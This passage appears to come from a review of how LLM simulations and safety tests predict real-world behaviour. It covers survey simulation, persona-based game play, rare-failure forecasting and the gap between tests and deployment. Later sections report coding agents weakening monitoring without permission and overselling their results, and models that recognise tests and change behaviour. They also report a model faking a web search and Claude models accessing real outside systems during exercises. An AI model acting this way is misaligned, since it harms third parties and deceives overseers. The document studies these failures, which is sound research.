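|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Training questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

New questions were harder for the model than new countries, and when the questions were new, using new countries as well made no difference. On the training questions, about three quarters of the improvement for African countries remained when the prompt named the wrong country (middle column). This suggests that much of what the model learned was how people in any country tend to answer a particular question, which it couldn't have learned for questions it had never seen.

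It is less clear how much harder new questions are. All the new questions came from one block of the questionnaire, and the model was already worse on that block before fine-tuning, by 0.061 for the African countries. After fine-tuning the difference was 0.098, so more than half of it may not be due to the questions being new. For the three Distil-Qwen models, the new questions were about as easy as the old ones by this measure. Cao and colleagues also found that all the models' predictions varied less between countries than the real answers did, and they caution against using such simulations today.

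Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, used the same split to test a method that learns the differences between groups. They first fine-tuned the model on the observed answers, as the other two teams did. They then used many pairs of groups that differ in one trait, such as living in a town or in the country, to estimate how that trait shifts the answers, and trained the model to reproduce the shift. With Llama-3-8B, the Wasserstein distance was 21% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on new questions, 12% lower on new countries and 9% lower when both were new. Huang and colleagues say the gain was smaller for new countries because the model learned the shifts from the training population, and these may not hold elsewhere.

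The method also stayed accurate for some groups with no respondents in the training sample. In that experiment, a group was a combination of answers to five or six background questions, such as a 64-year-old woman in Germany with a strong interest in politics and no trust in parties. The traits in a missing combination usually occur separately in other groups, so this is a milder test than withholding a continent.

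Huang and colleagues also compared the models with the small human sample used to train them, a baseline they say earlier work often left out. Averaged over five surveys, Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning had seven times the error of the sample itself. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an error 3% larger than the sample's, and the new method gave one 16% smaller. Someone who already has a thousand or more answers to a question may therefore gain little from a fine-tuned model. The case for using one is stronger when there are no answers yet, but without answers nobody can check its predictions.

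### Simulated respondents who resemble nobody

All of these scores measure one question at a time. Suppose half the population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A simulator whose respondents say yes to exactly one of the two, chosen at random, gets both percentages right, but none of its respondents gives a pair of answers that anyone in the population gives.

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested six language models for this problem using two American surveys. They treated each respondent's full set of answers as a point and measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one. Under their main settings, all six models did worse than a baseline that draws each answer independently from the real percentages, ignoring every connection between a person's answers. The models also did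 worse than a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model of correlated answers, fitted to the human data.

Other recent papers describe similar problems. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews evidence that neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey, and that simulated philosophers' views were more strongly correlated across questions than those of real philosophers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers vary too little, and notes that most studies don't compare language models with ordinary supervised learning. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites an experiment in which the order and labels of the options changed the models' answers.

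These findings limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the success on new groups. A model may predict how a new group divides on each question and still simulate its individual members poorly. This matters for a test that follows one simulated person through a conversation, where each reply should be consistent with the earlier ones.

### New preferences of simulated users

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, used simulated users to train an agent to fix software and do research. A language model played the users, who began with a vague request and had one of 20 preferences about how the agent should communicate, such as asking questions only at the beginning. The agent earned rewards for completing the task, asking questions that were easy to answer and respecting the preference. The researchers used 12 of the preferences for training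 and kept the other eight for testing.

The agent's score on the eight new preferences rose during training. When Sun and colleagues left out the reward for respecting preferences, the score rose at first but fell after about 100 training steps. The score on one new preference, which required the agent to write in a particular data format, fell from nearly 1.00 to about 0.30. An agent that trains only on completing tasks can therefore become worse at following instructions than it was at the start.

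One model, GPT-5-Nano, played the users, so the agent might have adapted to that model's habits. When four other models played the users, the agent respected the stated preference in 83% to 96% of the sessions in which it asked a question, compared with 89% for GPT-5-Nano. These figures combine old and new preferences, so they show that the agent can cope with a new simulator, but not whether it can cope with new preferences at the same time.

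Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents on 100 software tasks, in 300 sessions. The trained agent received an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. For a claim about new users, the sample size is at most 33 people, not 300 sessions. The improvement only partly carried over to real people. In the simulation, the trained agent hardly ever asked questions that took the user a lot of effort to answer, but with real users it asked more of them than the other two agents did. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator misjudging effort.

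### Personas that fit only one game

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) asked whether personas chosen with data from one game can predict how people play other games. The bounds for choosing prompts apply only to new cases from the same source. Manning and Horton cite Vapnik for the same limit on an ordinary split into training and test data.

Manning and Horton give the example of a game in which one person decides how much of \$20 to give to another. Suppose people give between \$6 and \$9. The prompt "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" will predict the test half of the data well, however one splits it, but it makes no sense when there is only \$5 to share. The prompt "You are self-interested but fair" could work for both amounts. To tell such prompts apart, they choose personas using one game and check them on a related but different one, an idea they take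 from invariant risk minimisation.

Their main experiments start from a game that Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. In the level-k theory of strategic reasoning, a level-0 player asks for 20. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on. Of the 108 students who played, 32% asked for 17, 30% for 18 and 12% for 19. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no persona, asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs.

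Manning and Horton wrote ten personas based on the theory, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and looked for the mixture whose answers came closest to the students'. They did the same with three sets of personas unrelated to strategic reasoning: historical figures, Myers–Briggs personality types, and "You always pick N" for each number from 11 to 20. They then tested each mixture, unchanged, on two variants of the game. In the "costless" variant, every request below 20 pays 17 shekels, so going lower costs nothing extra. In the "cycle" variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11.

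The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human answers and the simulated ones, where 0 is a perfect match:

| Personas | Original game | Costless variant | Cycle variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Levels of reasoning | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| "Always pick N" | 0 | worse than none | worse than none |
| Historical figures | 2.16 | worse than none | worse than none |
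| Personality types | 2.36 | worse than none | worse than none |

The exact values deserve some caution, because this divergence is infinite if even one person gives an answer that the model assigns zero probability. Researchers have to replace the zeros with small numbers, and a few unusual players can then strongly affect the result.

The historical figures and personality types didn't fit even the original game, although the search gave Julius Caesar 89% of the weight. The "Always pick N" personas fitted that game perfectly, since a mixture of them can reproduce any distribution over the ten numbers. But such a mixture gives the same answers whatever the rules are, and people's answers changed with the rules.

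Both sets have ten prompts and the same number of adjustable weights, so the number of candidates can't explain why the level-k personas carried over. A bound based on these counts gives both sets the same margin, which would also be correct for both if more students played the original game. The difference between the sets could appear only in a different game.

Manning and Horton next designed four new games, three with the numbers 1 to 10 and one with 1 to 7, and had 955 people play them online. The level-k personas, with their old weights, reduced the divergence by 53% to 73% compared with no persona. The "Always pick N" personas were bound to fail because they still called for numbers from 11 to 20. Subtracting 10 from the students' original answers gives the prediction these personas would make if rewritten for the new range, which is a fairer comparison. The level-k personas beat this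 prediction in two of the three games where the comparison is possible.

In a separate experiment with games about dividing money, Manning and Horton tuned a single prompt instead of choosing among fixed personas. The prompt gave ratings from 1 to 10 for self-interest, concern for fairness and concern for the total payoff, and they tuned these ratings on six simple games. The average error in the predicted share of people choosing each option fell from 0.42 to 0.20. In 20 more complicated games from the same earlier study, it fell from 0.52 to 0.17 for the first player and from 0.29 to 0.15 for the second. In eight new three-player games with 494 new participants, which differed most from the training games, it fell only from 0.259 to 0.206.

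### A random sample from 883,320 games

The experiments so far test a few games that the researchers picked. To get a result for a whole family of games, Manning and Horton defined the family in advance. They varied six features of the original game: the lowest number, the highest number, the size of the bonus, the rule for winning it, the rule for the guaranteed points, and a gap that some bonus rules use. Players might have to pick numbers that differ by exactly three, for example, or that have an even sum. Some games reward cooperation and others are competitive. Manning and Horton count 883,320 games, although multiplying out the options they list gives 883,200.

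Manning and Horton drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited 4,500 people online, about three per game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. They used the same ten level-k personas and kept the weights from the original game, which they had set months before the family of games existed. For each game they collected 100 answers from GPT-4o with these personas and 100 without any. They also calculated predictions from two economic models, a Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player responds to a mix of less sophisticated players.

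Some people chose numbers that a model never predicted. To avoid zero probabilities, Manning and Horton assumed that players follow the model 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random. The cognitive hierarchy model needed no such adjustment because it already includes random players. The table shows how much more probability the level-k personas gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did, and in what share of games they did better:

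| Alternative | Ratio of probabilities | Games in which the personas did better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a persona | 1.54 | 71.5% |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 | 64% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 62.2% |
| Equal probability for every number | 1.22 | not listed |

Equal probabilities predicted people about 1.26 times as well as GPT-4o without a persona (the headline 1.54 divided by the 1.22 in the last row), and better than both economic models. GPT-4o without a persona was therefore a weak baseline, and 1.22 is a better measure of how well the personas predicted human play. The personas were still clearly informative. Their top prediction matched a person's choice 24% of the time, and one of their top three did 53% of the time, compared with about 9% and 26% for random guessing over the range of options in these games.

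Before collecting the human data, Manning and Horton publicly registered the design, the agents' answers and the analysis, except for the comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model, which they added later. The registration matters because both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the company whose software ran the simulations. Horton is also an economic adviser to Anthropic.

### The sampling theorem

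For a game $x$, let $\Lambda(x)$ be the average, over everyone who might play it, of the logarithm of the probability that the personas give to the player's choice, minus the same logarithm for the alternative model. It is positive if the personas predict that game better. Manning and Horton want its average $\bar\Lambda$ over the family. They estimate it by calculating the same difference for the few people who played each sampled game, then averaging over the $n$ games. Their theorem has three assumptions:

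1. The games are a random sample from a known distribution that gives every game in the family a positive probability.
2. People are assigned to games at random, and their choices within a game are independent.
3. Both models give a positive probability to every choice that people might make, and the difference in logarithms has a finite variance.

The estimate is then correct on average, and for large $n$ it is approximately normally distributed with variance

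$$\frac1n\left(\mathrm{Var}[\Lambda(x)]+\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V_x}{m_x}\right]\right),$$

where $m_x$ is the number of people who played game $x$, and $V_x$ is the variance of the difference from one person to the next. The proof is short. Each game contributes one number, these numbers are independent draws from the same distribution, and the central limit theorem applies to their average. As with repeated runs of the same question, extra people per game reduce only the second term, so three people in each of 1,500 games give a more precise average than 450 people in each of ten.

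The theorem doesn't require the games to resemble one another. If the personas do well in some and badly in others, $\mathrm{Var}[\Lambda(x)]$ is large and the interval is wider. The theorem also holds if GPT-4o saw a few of the games in training, because the random sample includes such games in proportion to their share of the whole set.

With 1,490 games, the margin of error can be calculated without the normal approximation. Adding 20% random play limits each difference in logarithms to between −4.44 and 4.44, since no game has more than 21 options. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.31 at 95% confidence. The measured average against GPT-4o without a persona was 0.43, so the true average is at least 0.12, a ratio of 1.13. Against equal probabilities, the possible range is half as wide and the margin is 0.16, just below the measured average of 0.20.

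Because of a mistake in removing duplicates, the sample over-represented the seven bonus rules that ignore the gap. They made up about 60% of the draws but only 30% of the family. Manning and Horton call the deviation minor. The theorem still holds for the distribution they used. Correcting the weights would probably change little, because the personas did about equally well under most of the rules.

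The guarantee covers the average over the family, not any particular game. The average can be 0.43 even if many games have large negative values, and three players are far too few to tell which ones do. For a new game drawn at random, with about three new players, the best forecast is that the personas have about a 71.5% probability of beating unprompted GPT-4o. The theorem gives no probability for a game chosen out of interest. The forecast interval of Andrews and colleagues has the same restriction.

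The sample also contains only one mixture of personas, one language model and one source of participants. A developer who replaces GPT-4o, which is now an old model, would have to repeat the simulations but could reuse the human answers.

### Human play and the behaviour of agents

In all of these games, success means predicting what a person will do. The simulated players answer one at a time, without interacting. A persona that predicts people well may still be a poor member of a panel, since a panel can be accurate even if its agents behave unlike any human. The result therefore can't be applied to how groups of AI agents behave, although the same sampling method would work with a different loss.

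The family also contains only games that people play once. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models in a ten-round game where four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. People start by paying in about half of their money and then gradually reduce their contributions. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, whatever the size of the model, and didn't drop in the last round even when it was announced in the instructions. Teo concludes that each model's level of reasoning stays fixed during a game. This is a reason not to extend Manning and Horton's result to repeated play, although Teo's experiment doesn't replicate theirs because the models had no level-k personas.

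Simulations can also match people as a group but differ from them as individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine open models with people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players on a network choose between cooperating and exploiting their neighbours. Models that closely matched the overall course of cooperation did not reliably match individual behaviour. An evaluator who measures only the group's average could therefore approve a simulation whose members respond to their partners in ways that people don't, and the error might appear only when the partners change.

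## Behaviour in tests compared with behaviour in use

The error margins from a test apply to later cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Records of real use are a check on this assumption. It can fail because users bring different tasks, or because a model responds to signs that it is being tested. Even when it holds, a system may handle far more cases in use than in any test, so failures too rare to appear in the test can still happen.

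### Failures too rare for a test

Suppose the developer of the three-agent panel worries about a serious failure, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a drug, and sees none in 3,000 independent trials. If the failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is

$$(1-p)^{3000}\le e^{-3000p},$$

which drops to 5% when $p=\ln(20)/3000\approx0.001$. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore at most about 1 in 1,000. That would still allow 1,000 failures in a million uses. To guarantee a rate of at most one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

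The trials must also be independent. If the developer ran 300 settings ten times each, the guaranteed limit would be only 1 in 100.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be above zero even for a query that the model nearly always refuses. They estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to particular words. They then give each query a score of $-\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is its elicitation probability. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score among $n$ queries grows linearly with $\ln n$, so they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

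For example, suppose the worst query typically has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ in a set of 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ in a set of 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the line implies that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast probability is 0.002 for 10,000 queries and 0.017 for 100,000. If the system receives 100,000 queries in use, the worst of them would therefore cause a failure about once in 60 answers, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in a test of 1,000.

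Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since the true value for a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

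They also generated 100,000 system prompts with different roles and personalities, which is close to sampling personas. They then forecast the highest probability, under any of these prompts, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that seeks power. The average error was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which are the questions where a forecast matters most.

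All these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if attackers adjust their queries to the model, or if users find new uses for it.

### Different users and tasks

Some participants in the Concordia contest saw their agents' scores fall after development, when the scenarios and partners changed. Real users can differ just as much from one another. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language-model judge to examine about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the others from the staff of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. These are the shares of sessions with severe misbehaviour:

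| Behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review without permission | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling the success of the work | 1.8% | 0.1% |

At SWE-chat's rate, the 3,671 Transluce sessions would have contained about 70 severe cases of weakened monitoring. Transluce's rate of 0.0% means there was at most one. If there was one, and we treat the sessions as independent, the 95% upper limit for users like Transluce's would be 0.13%. That is about a fifteenth of SWE-chat's rate, so the limit would be badly wrong for SWE-chat's users. The users, their projects and the models they chose may all have contributed to the difference. Zhang warns against comparing models with these data, since each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

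A developer can reduce this problem by building the test from records of use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 models. The researchers took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers applied the same grading to real conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

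The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes in rates of misbehaviour. Of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 that OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts could also forecast, it got the direction right for 12, and the usual tests for 7. It was closer than the naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

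The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

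This is the most direct check here of a forecast against later use, but it covers only single replies by one model. It doesn't cover conversations that develop differently because the new model answered differently, and a panel of agents would have many of these among its own members. The sample, like any other, can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

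### Models that recognise tests

Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. For a class rich enough to reproduce these judgements, half the divergence between tests and use in the domain-adaptation bound is therefore at least 0.93, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, which made them much harder to distinguish from real ones.

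Models also reason about testing and oversight unprompted. In the same study, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% of transcripts from one group of alignment tests and 76% from another, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. The second group had about 1,000 transcripts, so only about 240 show what the model does without such reasoning. Those 240 are not a random sample, which collecting more transcripts of the same kind would not fix.

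A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently as a result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true objective or a false one changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps between tests and use.

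A small experiment found a change in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into an improper shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment used only one task, and peralice describes the results as very tentative. The added sentence also gives a hint of what the benchmark measures, so it may work more like Hsu and Arnesen's stated objectives than like a bare statement that the task is a test.

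A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in use, and a correction estimated for one model may be wrong for the next. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the published results give little idea of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Without knowing both, nobody can adjust the test results for that effect.

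### The 2026 incidents

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

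Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that everything was simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself after realising that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so the original run was a poor guide to its usual behaviour.

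Anthropic had not foreseen any of this from its tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved by permitted means. It has since built one, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about what they would do in a real one.

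Such incidents can happen without a configuration error. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes one in a test where the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people beyond the limits of their task.

The incidents are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run per 23,500 transcripts. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run per 69 million. The two figures differ by a factor of about 3,000 because most of the additional transcripts gave the models no comparable opportunity. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. All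 four incidents came from exercises built by the same outside partner. Each run involved a single model, so the incidents provide no evidence about groups of models.

### Populations of agents in public use

For groups of agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of a "wide validity gap" between tests and deployment, because the agents and the links between them may change. Very few field studies measure this gap. Most recent field studies use Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and compare its agents with humans or with earlier simulations of other agents, not with tests of the same agents.

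In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, varying the persona, the language model or the operating rules. Personas had the largest effect on the length of posts and comments. An "Oracle", instructed to speak rarely, averaged 9 words and an "Explainer" averaged 261, while agents without a special persona averaged between 92 and 216 depending on the model. Wilson and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 simulation of 25 agents in a small town, where social behaviour came mainly from the agents' memory and reflection rather than their initial prompts.

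The contrast is weak evidence of a gap between tests and use. The simulation measured things like the spread of rumours, not the length of messages. Also, much of the effect of personas comes from the Oracle, and without it the longest average is only about three times the shortest. Each persona had one agent, so about 400 sessions per agent are little evidence of how another persona would behave.

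*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days on Moltbook. It found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and that only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks. Agents in the simulated town, by contrast, had formed relationships and organised events. But those agents had goals and a lasting memory, which the Moltbook agents mostly lacked, so the difference may come from the agents' design rather than the move to public use.

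Moltbook's agents also regularly fetch a shared file of instructions and follow it. The platform changed its instructions six times during the study, and one redesign halved the number of daily posts. A forecast from the first month could therefore have suddenly failed without any change in the agents' models or personas. Because the agents share instructions, 120,000 of them provide far fewer than 120,000 independent observations.

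### Unknown causes and unknown numbers of uses

Observation alone can't show why agents behaved as they did. The archive used in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) doesn't record which model each agent runs on. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that agents acting autonomously and agents under human influence wrote about different topics, so a striking post may reflect instructions from the agent's owner. To separate these causes, researchers would have to assign models, personas or instructions to agents at random. A change in the shared instructions reaches all the agents at about the same time, so it allows only a before-and-after comparison.

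Calculating a failure rate also requires counting the occasions on which a failure could have happened. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, while the archive contains 90,704 active ones over about three weeks. If 900 agents had published a secret access key, that would be about 1% of the active agents but only 0.06% of the registered ones. Neither percentage accounts for how many agents had a key to publish.

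Sometimes researchers cannot see even the failures. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) studied 626 agents on an encrypted network. The available data showed which agents had chosen to trust one another, but not what they wrote.
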